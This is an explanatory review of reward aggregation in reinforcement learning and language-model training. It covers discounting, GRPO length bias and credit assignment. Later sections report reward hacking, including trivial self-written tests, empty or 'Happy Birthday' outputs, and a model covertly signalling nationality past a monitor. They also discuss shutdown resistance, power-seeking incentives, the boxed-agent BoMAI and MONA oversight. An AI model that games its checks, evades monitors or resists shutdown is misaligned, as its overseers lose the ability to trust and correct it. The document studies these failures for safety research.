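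Correct beliefs don't help an agent that assumes people choose by partial return when they actually choose by bootstrapped return. Marklund and Van Roy describe two actions with rewards of 0 and 0.5. One clip shows the first action leading to a state with an expected future return of 1, and the other shows the second action leading to a state with an expected future return of −1. People prefer the first clip because its bootstrapped return is 1, compared with −0.5 for the second. If the data contain enough pairs like this, the agent concludes that the first action has the higher reward.

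Assuming cumulative advantage can fail even if people judge only what they see. In another of their examples, staying in a good state gives slightly less reward than moving to a bad one, where every later step gives a reward of −1. Someone who judges single steps by partial return prefers the move. An agent that assumes cumulative advantage infers from this preference that moving is the best long-run action, and ends up in the bad state.

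A theorem with two conditions explains the success of bootstrapped return. First, some reward function must express the person's preferences over endless futures, which they rank by average reward, with ties broken by earlier gains. Second, the person must judge each clip by imagining a single future in which the clip has no permanent effect on how often each state occurs. Under these conditions, the learned reward differs from the true one by the same constant in every state, and the person's beliefs affect only that constant.

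The theorem therefore recovers the reward by assuming the aggregation rule. Its second condition also fails for someone who thinks a clip shows the robot permanently losing an arm.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed that the robot could pass through the walls and reappear on the opposite side. The agent recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both clips in a choice ended in the same state. The experiment shows that the method works for people who choose by bootstrapped return, but it doesn't test whether real people choose that way.

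### When means become ends

An agent that assumes partial return tends to assign reward to states that people value only for what they lead to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much harm a small confusion of this kind can do when an agent maximises average reward.

Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. If it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability and reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which has a large reward and leads back to the common state.

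Suppose the chance of leaving the common state is 1% and the goal is worth 100. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. An agent that stays in the intermediate state earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

Now suppose the learned reward is 97% true reward and 3% value. A state's value is the reward people expect from that state onwards, relative to the long-run average. The table sets the value of the common state to 0.

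| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

Under the learned reward, staying in the intermediate state earns 1.9 per step and moving on earns about 1.0, so the agent stays. With these numbers, any confusion above about 2% makes it stay. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of confusion, a large enough reward at the goal and a small enough chance of leaving the common state produce the worst possible average.

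How the agent aggregates reward also affects whether the confusion does harm. If it maximises a discounted sum of the same learned reward, it still moves on when γ is 0.99 but stays when γ is 0.995. The more patient agent does worse because it gives more weight to an error that repeats forever.

Training on people's choices can produce far more than 3% confusion. Suppose each pair of clips shows two single steps from the same state, so the clips differ only in the state they reach. An agent that assumes partial return then attributes the person's whole preference to the reward of that state. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose by bootstrapped return and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. In the three-state example, the agent then stays in the intermediate state if the goal is worth more than about 1.01. Longer clips produce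 a mixture of reward and value.

The danger is greatest when the agent can't return often to the states that matter most but can linger in a state that leads to them. Ibarz and colleagues saw something similar in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. Their agent, trained on a learned reward, stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder that might keep persuading a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute without ever building up to a cure, because a cured patient would stop coming. They concede that real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value, and they leave a general theorem to later work.

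Knox and colleagues found that using advantage as the reward, by contrast, leaves the best policy unchanged if the agent learns the advantages exactly. In the three-state example, staying in the intermediate state has an advantage of about −2 and moving on has an advantage of 0, so the agent moves on.

Exact advantages also make the agent's discount factor, γ, irrelevant to which actions are best. The best action earns 0 at every step and no action earns more, so choosing it is optimal under any γ. But the person's discounting has already shaped the advantages. If an impatient person thinks a quick, small reward is the best option, that option gets an advantage of 0, and a designer can't make the agent more patient by raising γ. In experiments by Knox and colleagues, agents that maximised approximate advantages did poorly in a set of episodic tasks.

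### Assuming the wrong discount factor

Designers can also infer reward by watching what people do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. They usually assume that people discount future reward by a constant factor γ, and they have to choose its value.

Suppose a person can live in room A or room B and earns a reward of 1 for every step that ends in room A. The person always prefers room A. The table shows their true reward function and another that a designer could infer from this behaviour.

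| Step | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 1 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | −196 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 4 |
| Move from B to A | 1 | 201 |

With γ at 0.98, both functions rank all policies the same way. Starting in room A, staying there is worth 50 under either function, and moving permanently to room B is worth 0. If the person's discount factor really is 0.98, we can't tell the two functions apart by watching them in these rooms, however long we watch.

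Potential shaping turns the first function into the second. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here Φ is 0 for room A and −200 for room B. In a discounted sum with the same γ, the Φ terms from consecutive steps cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which no action can affect.

With any other γ, the terms don't cancel. For an agent that maximises the inferred reward with γ = 0.99, moving to room B for good is worth 200 and staying in room A is worth 100. Each step that ends in room B gets a false bonus of 2, which is 200 times the difference between the two discount factors. A smaller difference doesn't guarantee a smaller bonus, because Φ can be larger.

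Suppose the person's γ is 0.99 but the designer assumes 0.98. The designer can infer the second function, because it explains the person's preference for room A. An agent that plans with 0.98 stays in room A, as the person does. If the designer later corrects the agent's γ to 0.99 without inferring the reward again, the agent moves to room B.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that nearly all standard methods need exactly the right γ to guarantee that the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. They presumed that a nearly correct γ would give similar policies. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that this isn't guaranteed. It measures the distance between two reward functions from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when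 they rank them in reverse. As long as actions affect what happens next, no method of this kind can guarantee a distance below 0.5, however small the error in γ.

This result concerns the worst case, which designers can sometimes rule out. If the reward for a step could depend only on the room where it ends, the designer could not infer the second function, because it gives 1 for staying in room A and 201 for arriving there. Skalse and Abate suggest such restrictions but warn that the true reward has to satisfy them too. They also note that estimates of how strongly people discount vary widely, so even a nearly correct γ may be hard to find.

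People may not discount future reward by a constant γ. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite extensive evidence that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. No constant γ fits someone who plans to pass up $100 and wait an extra day for $110, but takes the $100 when the time comes. A method that assumes a constant γ has to attribute the reversal to something else, such as a mistake or an extra reward for the $100.

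More realistic models of behaviour should help. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced them. Learning the model and the reward together from the same behaviour is harder. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest joint explanation always allows some explanations that fit the data but get the person's goals badly wrong.

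### People whose preferences change

So far the person's reward function has stayed the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies people whose preferences change, sometimes because of the AI system itself. The designer then has to decide which version of the person's preferences to use to score each step, as well as how to add up the scores.

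In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates seeing one at −100. After seeing it, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each further one at +100, but he returns to his old views if the system stops showing them. Suppose doing nothing always scores 0 and the system runs for five steps.

| Preferences that score each step | Always show conspiracies | Do nothing | Better policy |
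|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at that step | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | 0 | Show conspiracies |
| Bob's at the end | 500 | 0 | Show conspiracies |
| Bob's at the start | −500 | 0 | Do nothing |

Scoring by Bob's preferences at each step gives the system a reason to make him easier to please, though it may seem the most natural choice because he is the one living through it. Carroll and colleagues say that recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to scoring this way. Scoring by his final preferences leaves the system even freer to influence him, because his original objection no longer counts. They compare scoring by final preferences with the usual training of language models on people's ratings of finished answers.

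Following Bob's initial preferences protects him only if those preferences were good. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one under the same rule. The rule can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that follows his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then scores every step at −10.

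Carroll and colleagues compare five other objectives:

- **Natural shifts** scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had without the system. This allows for ordinary changes of mind, but the system can't help the person improve on that course, and it would still push Derek into poetry.
- **Constrained real-time reward** uses the person's preferences at each step but forbids the system to alter how they develop. In most of the examples, this leaves the system nothing to do.
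- **Myopic reward** counts only the present step. The system may still show clickbait, which pleases people at first and later costs it their trust.
- **Privileged reward** uses one set of preferences that the designer considers correct, for instance those the person would have without cognitive biases. The designer has to decide which set that is, and following it can still change the person's preferences in unwanted ways.
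- **ParetoUD** requires that every set of preferences the person could come to have rates the system at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it chooses one that no other passing policy improves on for some preferences without being worse for others. In Bob's case only inaction passes.

### Is any of these rules neutral?

Carroll and colleagues argue that choosing among these objectives is a moral choice that mathematics can't settle. Suppose we keep Bob's numbers but replace the conspiracy theories with exercise sessions. Bob hates the first session, enjoys every later one, and loses the taste for them if he stops. Many people who would condemn the conspiracy system would approve of the exercise system, but a rule based only on the numbers treats them the same.

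Adding up Bob's scores at each step also assumes that both versions of him use the same scale, but preferences don't determine the unit of reward. Dividing the conspiracy theorist's scores by 10 leaves his preferences unchanged but lowers the total from 300 to −60, so the system should now do nothing. Combining the objectives of several people raises the same problem.

ParetoUD comes closest to neutrality. It doesn't need a common scale, because it uses each set of preferences only to compare the system with inaction. But using it still means taking two moral positions. The first is that inaction is the standard a system has to beat. The second is that every set of preferences the person could come to have should get a veto, including those that only manipulation would produce.

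Carroll and colleagues show that even when one policy is best by every version of a person's preferences, scoring each step by the person's preferences at that step can favour a different policy. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends with changing preferences even without a theory of how to do it.

The problem also arises when only time has passed. Even if a designer correctly infers that someone discounts hyperbolically, an agent acting for that person must still follow either their earlier plan or their later decision, and the inferred reward doesn't determine which.

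## Summing, averaging and taking the minimum in language-model training

Besides learning from people's choices, language models can learn from problems whose answers a program can check. The model is the policy, and at each step its action is to produce the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The run ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

A step can also be larger than a token. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) treats each step of a written solution as one action. For an agent that uses tools, *Self-Credit* (2026) treats each turn as a step, where a turn consists of some reasoning, a tool call and the tool's reply.

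An outcome reward is a single number given at the end, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward scores every step of the reasoning and typically comes from a second model trained to score them.

Even with an outcome reward, the aggregation rule affects which correct answer is best. Suppose a correct answer receives a reward of 1 at its final step and 0 at every earlier step. Its total and maximum reward are both 1, however long it is, but its mean reward and discounted sum fall as it gets longer.

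### Discounting a single final reward

Nearly all training programs for language models set the discount factor γ to 1, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a review of the field. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is then worth as much as one of 300. With γ at 0.9999, the short answer would be worth 0.97 and the long one about a ten-trillionth.

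Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use a discount to make models reason more briefly. If a model answers correctly with probability p and its correct answers have an average length of L tokens, then for γ close to 1 its expected return is about

p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)).

As γ approaches 1, the length term vanishes, so length only breaks ties between equally accurate policies. Ayoub and colleagues prove that Blackwell's theorem still holds when the policy must come from a finite set, so for every γ between some threshold and 1, the optimal policy is the briefest of the most accurate ones.

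The threshold can be very close to 1. Suppose a model can answer in 200 tokens with 90% accuracy or in 1,000 tokens with 95% accuracy. The longer answer has the higher return only if γ is above about 0.99993. A designer who chose 0.9999 would give up five percentage points of accuracy for a shorter answer, perhaps without meaning to.

In experiments on mathematics problems, Ayoub and colleagues discounted only the reward for correctness, counting only reasoning tokens. Responses became substantially shorter, while accuracy matched that of undiscounted training. The researchers gave the discounted method more attempts so that both methods processed a similar number of tokens, and the extra attempts may have helped accuracy.

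Discounting can also shorten a model's interaction with its environment. *GEM* (2025) describes a small model learning to guess a number between 1 and 50 from feedback on whether each guess is too high or too low. Lower values of the discount factor γ led to fewer guesses and moved the model towards binary search, which needs at most six.

### How GRPO compares answers

A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older algorithm PPO usually needs a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate expected returns. GRPO replaces that model with a comparison between several answers to the same question:

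1. The model writes a group of answers, 64 in the case of DeepSeekMath.
2. A reward model or a checking program scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. It makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. It averages over the tokens within each answer, then over the answers.

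GRPO also limits how much one update can change a token's probability and penalises the model for drifting away from a reference model.

Standard GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it can't discount each turn separately, and *GEM* calls it incompatible with discounting. Ayoub and colleagues avoid the problem by discounting the final score before GRPO compares the answers.

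### Why dividing by length favours long wrong answers

Averaging over the tokens in each answer means dividing by the answer's length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this biases the model towards shorter correct answers and longer incorrect ones.

In a group of four answers, two right and two wrong, the mean score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The table shows how strongly one update pushes each token's probability up or down. The last column weights every token in the group equally, as the later method DAPO does.

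| Answer | Advantage | Push per token, GRPO | Push per token, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.0025 | +0.001 |
| Right, 400 tokens | +1 | +0.0006 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.0025 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −1 | −0.0006 | −0.001 |

Under GRPO, a wrong answer can reduce its penalty per token by getting longer.

This amounts to a different aggregation rule. If we treat the group's mean and standard deviation as fixed and ignore the limit on updates, GRPO's weights push the model to maximise the expected value of

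(score − group mean) / length.

In the example, the four answers are worth 0.005, 0.00125, −0.005 and −0.00125, so the long wrong answer ranks above the short wrong one. Without the subtraction, wrong answers would be worth 0 at any length. The preference for long wrong answers therefore comes from combining the subtraction with the division.

Liu and colleagues remove the divisions by length and by the standard deviation, and call the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each method. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter on test questions, with similar accuracy.

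A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 43.3% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after 27 hours of training with the corrected method on eight GPUs. It averaged 51.4% over five benchmarks, compared with 48.0% for PRIME-Zero-7B, a similar model. These scores depend on the whole training recipe, so they don't isolate the effect of the correction.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) also supports the explanation that wrong answers drive the growth in length. It compares two versions of another training method, and the version trained on both right and wrong answers writes longer responses than the one trained only on right answers.

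PPO's formula does not divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five popular open-source implementations they checked. They suspect programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every text block has the same length, so dividing by it is harmless.

### Giving every token the same weight

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, criticises GRPO's averaging for a related reason. Very long answers often contain gibberish and repetition, and GRPO's averaging barely penalises each bad token in them. DAPO instead sums the loss terms for all tokens in the group and divides by the total number of tokens.

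A 400-token answer then has four times the total influence of a 100-token answer. *HISPO* (2026) notes that this gives long answers more total weight than GRPO does. The extra weight follows from maximising expected reward and is not a new bias. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability, which training adjusts, is a sum with one term per token, and each term gets the full advantage.

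*λ-GRPO* (2025) calls the corrections in DAPO and Dr. GRPO heuristic and proposes that the model learn the weights instead. The criticism fits DAPO better than Dr. GRPO, whose weights follow from the usual objective. DAPO still divides by the standard deviation. It also divides by the group's total token count, so a token counts for less when the other answers in its group are long.

DAPO's averaging raised accuracy on AIME 2024 only from 41% to 42%, although training also became more stable. DAPO's changes were added one after another, so this gain might have been different in another order.

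They also penalised length directly. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then rises with each extra token to a full point at 20,480. A right answer of 18,432 tokens therefore scores 0.5 instead of 1. Because the penalty is part of the reward, it changes the objective openly, and the designers can see exactly where it starts.

### Changing the objective or reducing the noise

Some of these adjustments change which answers are best, and others only help the model learn the same objective with less random variation.

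Subtracting a baseline, such as the average score, is the standard way to reduce noise in the updates. Suppose a model has one adjustable number that controls whether it writes answer A, which is right, or answer B, which is wrong, and each currently has a probability of one half. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to that number is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and the update is the score times this derivative. With scores of 1 for A and 0 for B, the update is 0.5 when the model writes A and 0 when it writes B, an average of 0.25. If we first subtract the average score of 0.5 from both scores, the update is 0.25 in either case, which removes the noise without changing the average.

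Liu and colleagues prove this for any baseline that doesn't depend on the token being chosen. GRPO's group mean includes the answer's own score, but including it only shrinks the average update. With four answers, the update is three quarters of the size it would otherwise be.

| Adjustment | Effect on the average update | Changes the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group's mean score | Shrinks it slightly | No |
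| Divide by a constant | Rescales it | No |
| Replace questions that the model got all right or all wrong | Rescales it | No |
| Divide by the answer's length | Favours short right answers and long wrong ones | Yes |
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | Gives more weight to very easy and very hard questions | Yes |
| Set γ below 1 | Favours short right answers | Yes |

Replacing questions whose sampled answers all get the same score doesn't change the objective, because those answers have zero advantage and so produce no update. This replacement was DAPO's last addition, and it raised accuracy from 42% to 50%, far more than the change in averaging did.

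Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts relative to the others, not how reward adds up over time. If the model answers each question 64 times, a question it gets right once has about four times the weight of one it gets right half the time.

Subtracting a baseline can change the objective if the total subtracted depends on what the model writes. Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average step score at every step. If the average is 0.1, a ten-step answer loses 1 in total, while a one-step answer loses 0.1. Their model learned to write its whole solution as one very long step.

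### The minimum of the step scores

Process rewards score each step of a response, and these scores are also usually summed. DeepSeekMath defines a token's advantage as the sum of the normalised step scores from that token onward.

Cheng and colleagues argue that reasoning needs a different rule because one wrong step can spoil a solution. Consider two responses with these step scores:

| Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
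|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | **1.9** | **0.63** | 0.1 |
| 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.60 | **0.6** |

The first response scores better by sum and by mean, even though its last step is almost certainly wrong. Developers tend to use the minimum when they choose among several finished answers by their step scores, so training with a sum optimises a different quantity from the one used for selection.

Their method gives each step up to and including the worst one a return equal to the worst step's score, and gives later steps 0. For scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, the returns are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, whereas summing gives 1.9, 1.0 and 0.9.

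To use existing software, they keep the sum and change the rewards, as Nägele and colleagues do. They multiply each score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/T), with the weights adding up to 1. When T is small, nearly all the weight goes to the lowest score. With T at 0.1, which they use in their experiments, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.0003, 0.0003 and 0.0999, which add up to about 0.1, the lowest score. The weights can be calculated only after the response is finished, because each one depends on all the scores.

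They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the same step-scoring model under both rules. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| Step scores, summed | About 30% after 80 updates |
| Step scores, minimum | 48.3% |
| Checked final answers only | 48.3% |
| Step scores, minimum, plus checked answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

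(Cheng and colleagues report 49.3% for step scores with the minimum, but the five results they list average 48.3%.)

Training with the sum of the step scores collapsed after 25 updates. The scoring model rated steps that only planned the solution more highly than steps that carried it out, so the language model learned to plan without solving anything. This is reward hacking, since the score rises while the work gets worse. With the minimum step score, the language model could no longer gain reward by adding more highly rated steps.

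The size of the scores may explain part of the difference. Summed scores grow with the number of steps, so they can cause larger and less stable updates, and Cheng and colleagues credit the minimum's narrower range with stabilising training. A comparison with the mean, which has the same range as the individual step scores, would help separate this effect from the change in what counts as a good answer.

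Taking the minimum only delayed reward hacking. In the run that used step scores alone, the model began to produce empty responses or phrases such as "Happy Birthday" after 270 updates. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the scoring model, whose score for a step doesn't depend on whether another step follows. The minimum may also contribute, because attempting the problem after one harmless, highly rated sentence doesn't increase the reward, much as staying upright didn't increase it for the simulated robot Hopper. Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems largely prevented the reward hacking.

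Taking the minimum also undervalues recovery from mistakes. A response that makes a mistake, notices it and reaches the right answer can have the same minimum as one that never recovers, so the steps that fix the mistake add no reward. Also rewarding a final answer that is checked and found correct restores some of that credit.

### Credit over long agent runs

An agent that fixes software may take 100 turns before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) says that researchers have tested credit-assignment methods on runs of 5 to 30 turns, while software agents routinely take 50 to 100 or more. A single final reward can rank a successful run above a failed one, but it can't distinguish useful tool calls from redundant ones within the same run, as *TRACE* (2026) points out.

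*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reruns the task's acceptance checks after every turn and rewards the change in the fraction that pass. In its example, a user wants an agent to move a wake-up alarm earlier and turn off two others. If there are three checks, an agent that moves the alarm and turns off one of the others passes two thirds of them. It gets positive reward on those two turns and none for reading the list of alarms. The rewards add up to the final progress, so an agent can't earn more by undoing and redoing its work.

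That guarantee holds only when γ is 1, the value they use. With γ at 0.95, the effective horizon is 20 turns. The first turn of a successful run gets 63% of the final reward if the run takes 10 turns, 14% if it takes 40 and 0.6% if it takes 100. Ma and colleagues found that discounting made runs shorter, but the models also solved fewer hard tasks. Undiscounted training did better for all three model sizes they tested.

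The table shows the share of ordinary test tasks completed in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, final reward only | 66.3% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, final reward plus final progress | 65.4% | 76.4% |
| GiGPO, progress at each turn, γ = 0.95 | 64.5% | 57.0% |
| ProCredit, progress at each turn, γ = 1 | 71.5% | 78.7% |

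Any complete run gets the same score under the second and fourth methods. ProCredit's advantage over the second method therefore seems to come mostly from less noisy learning, because it credits progress to the turn that produced it. GiGPO also compares steps differently, but Ma and colleagues attribute its poor results to its discount factor.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses information available after a run ends to estimate how much each step contributed. Such methods can leave the objective unchanged, provided they only redistribute credit for the same total reward.

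### What developers disclose

Knowing that a developer used GRPO is not enough to tell how reward was aggregated. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* divides by length, but the formula in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the same company, treats each answer as a whole and does not divide by length. The code may also differ from the published formula, as the five PPO implementations showed.

Other reports disclose part of their training method. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), which describes an agent for research questions, uses GRPO with an outcome reward. One language model judges every answer, and a second judges the uncertain cases. *DAPO* (2025) says that OpenAI's account of its o1 model and DeepSeek's report on R1 concealed key training details. DAPO's developers released their own code and data.

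Liu and colleagues measured the average length of right and wrong answers before and after the training that produced DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early version of R1. Both became about eight times as long, with right answers growing from 621 to 4,965 characters and wrong ones from 1,039 to 8,206. A bias towards long wrong answers should have lengthened the wrong ones by a larger factor, unless the model's new ability to solve harder problems hid the effect. Without the code that computed the updates, outsiders can't tell how much of the growth came from better reasoning and how much from dividing by length.

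## Limiting how far ahead an agent cares

With γ at 1, a software agent that needs 100 turns to finish a job gets full credit for early work that leads to reward only at the end. If training instils that objective, the agent has a reason to do anything early that raises its later reward. That could include careful preparation, but also acquiring money and computing power or preventing anyone from switching it off. An agent that counts only near-term reward has less to gain from any of these.

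An action that gives a reward of −1 now and 3 ten steps later has value 3γ¹⁰ − 1, which is positive only if γ is above about 0.896.

| Objective | Present value of the 3 | Value of the action | Does the agent take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 0.003 | −0.997 | No |
| γ = 0.8 | 0.32 | −0.68 | No |
| γ = 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.05 | Yes |
| γ = 0.99 | 2.71 | 1.71 | Yes |
| Plain sum, no end | 3 | 2 | Yes |
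| Plain sum, five-step episode | 0 | −1 | No |

The same numbers could describe preparing a drug trial or disabling an off switch, so a limit that removes the incentive for one also removes it for the other. Discounting shrinks distant reward without eliminating it. Even with γ at 0.5, the agent would take the action for a return above 1,024. In a five-step episode it wouldn't take it for any return. (A fixed lookahead is no substitute for a fixed end, because it can make an agent postpone a reward forever.)

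*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) connects the horizon to shutdown. In its model, the agent gets one last reward when it shuts down, but it can return to some other state again and again. If shutting down is best under a given reward function, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and that other state means shutting down is no longer best when γ is high enough.

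For example, suppose shutting down gives a reward of 10 at the next step, while a room takes three steps to reach and then gives a reward of 1 at every step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, shutting down is worth 9 and the room 7.3. Swapping the two rewards makes shutting down worth 0.9 and the room 72.9. With γ at 0.2, shutting down is best both before and after the swap.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the situations the agent met in training. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) finds this implausible because trained systems generalise from what they have learned. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an albino one just because they haven't seen one before. The theorem therefore explains why a long horizon can favour staying switched on, but it is poor evidence about how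 often trained agents would resist shutdown.

### An agent sealed in a room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that counts reward only within the current episode and can't affect the outside world until the episode is over. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and all its remaining steps get a reward of 0. The next episode starts only when an operator is inside and the door has locked again.

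The agent maximises the plain sum of its rewards within the current episode. It could try to persuade the operator to copy its program onto other computers after leaving, but every reward it counts is fixed by the time the operator leaves. The plan is therefore worthless to it, even if it would bring enormous reward in later episodes.

This argument requires the agent to understand where its rewards come from, but two explanations fit its experience equally well. The reward could be the number the operator types or the number in the computer's memory. An agent that believed the second explanation might trick the operator into starting an outside process that later altered the memory.

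Cohen and colleagues try to make the agent favour the first explanation. Each hypothesis is a program with limited working memory for predicting what happens during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Every extra cell of episode memory multiplies a hypothesis's initial weight by β, a number below 1. If β is 0.5, a hypothesis that needs ten more cells than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. Simulating the outside world during an episode should take more memory than simulating only the room, so the agent should come to treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

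They prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over its choices for some episodes while it is learning. They also prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually stops using hypotheses that give it a reason to influence the outside world. The safety argument needs several assumptions:

- No information leaves the room while the door is closed.
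- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- The agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true way of choosing actions.
- Any sufficiently accurate hypothesis in which the agent's outside influence affects its current rewards needs more memory than the true one.

The last assumption has little supporting evidence. Cohen and colleagues looked at programs that scored above the median on OpenAI Gym, a public collection of reinforcement-learning tasks, and found that programs for larger environments used more memory. They call this a proof of concept, and it concerns programs that play games rather than hypotheses about a room and the world around it.

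The guarantee also puts no limit on how long the agent takes to become safe. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. They admit that this part of the argument is informal.

No computer could run BoMAI. Cohen and colleagues reply that theory often comes first, as the minimax method for games came before the game-playing program AlphaZero. A more practical objection is that the agent earns reward for convincing the operator, whether or not it is right. If the operator asks for a cancer treatment, the agent gains nothing if the treatment works in patients next year. Cohen and colleagues answer that people can recover from a bad proposal. Once people discover the fault, they can ask the agent for the best argument against its next proposal and become better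 judges. That seems right for faults that appear quickly, but less so for a treatment whose side effects take ten years to appear.

The agent might also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it high reward, and it would have no reason to call the threat off afterwards. Cohen and colleagues point out that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing. This works only if the operator knows what to refrain from doing, and an operator could carry out the agent's plan without realising it. The agent also has a reason to keep the operator in the room, because it would lose reward if the episode ended early. A time limit on the episode prevents it from doing this indefinitely.

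### Replacing foresight with approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, shorten the horizon to a single step and let an overseer supply the foresight. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and its developers work at Google DeepMind. At each step, the agent maximises

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects.

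In the earlier example, an action gives a reward of −1 now and 3 ten steps later. If the overseer expects the later benefit and gives an approval of 3, the action scores 2 and the agent takes it. If the overseer sees no point in the action and gives an approval of 0, the action scores −1 and the agent declines it, even if the agent could have foreseen the benefit itself.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return from an undesired plan that needs at least two steps to work. Farquhar and colleagues analyze the agent's incentives using a diagram of what influences what, like those of Everitt and colleagues. They prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all its later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present ones. The present reward includes the overseer's approval, so a MONA agent may still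 try to mislead the overseer.

They compared the two kinds of training in three environments, with the same rewards for both. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming task and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for writing valid, correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and programs that passed without solving the problem. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. The starting point was artificial because the researchers had told the model to write like a bad programmer so that training could improve it.

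In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its performance.

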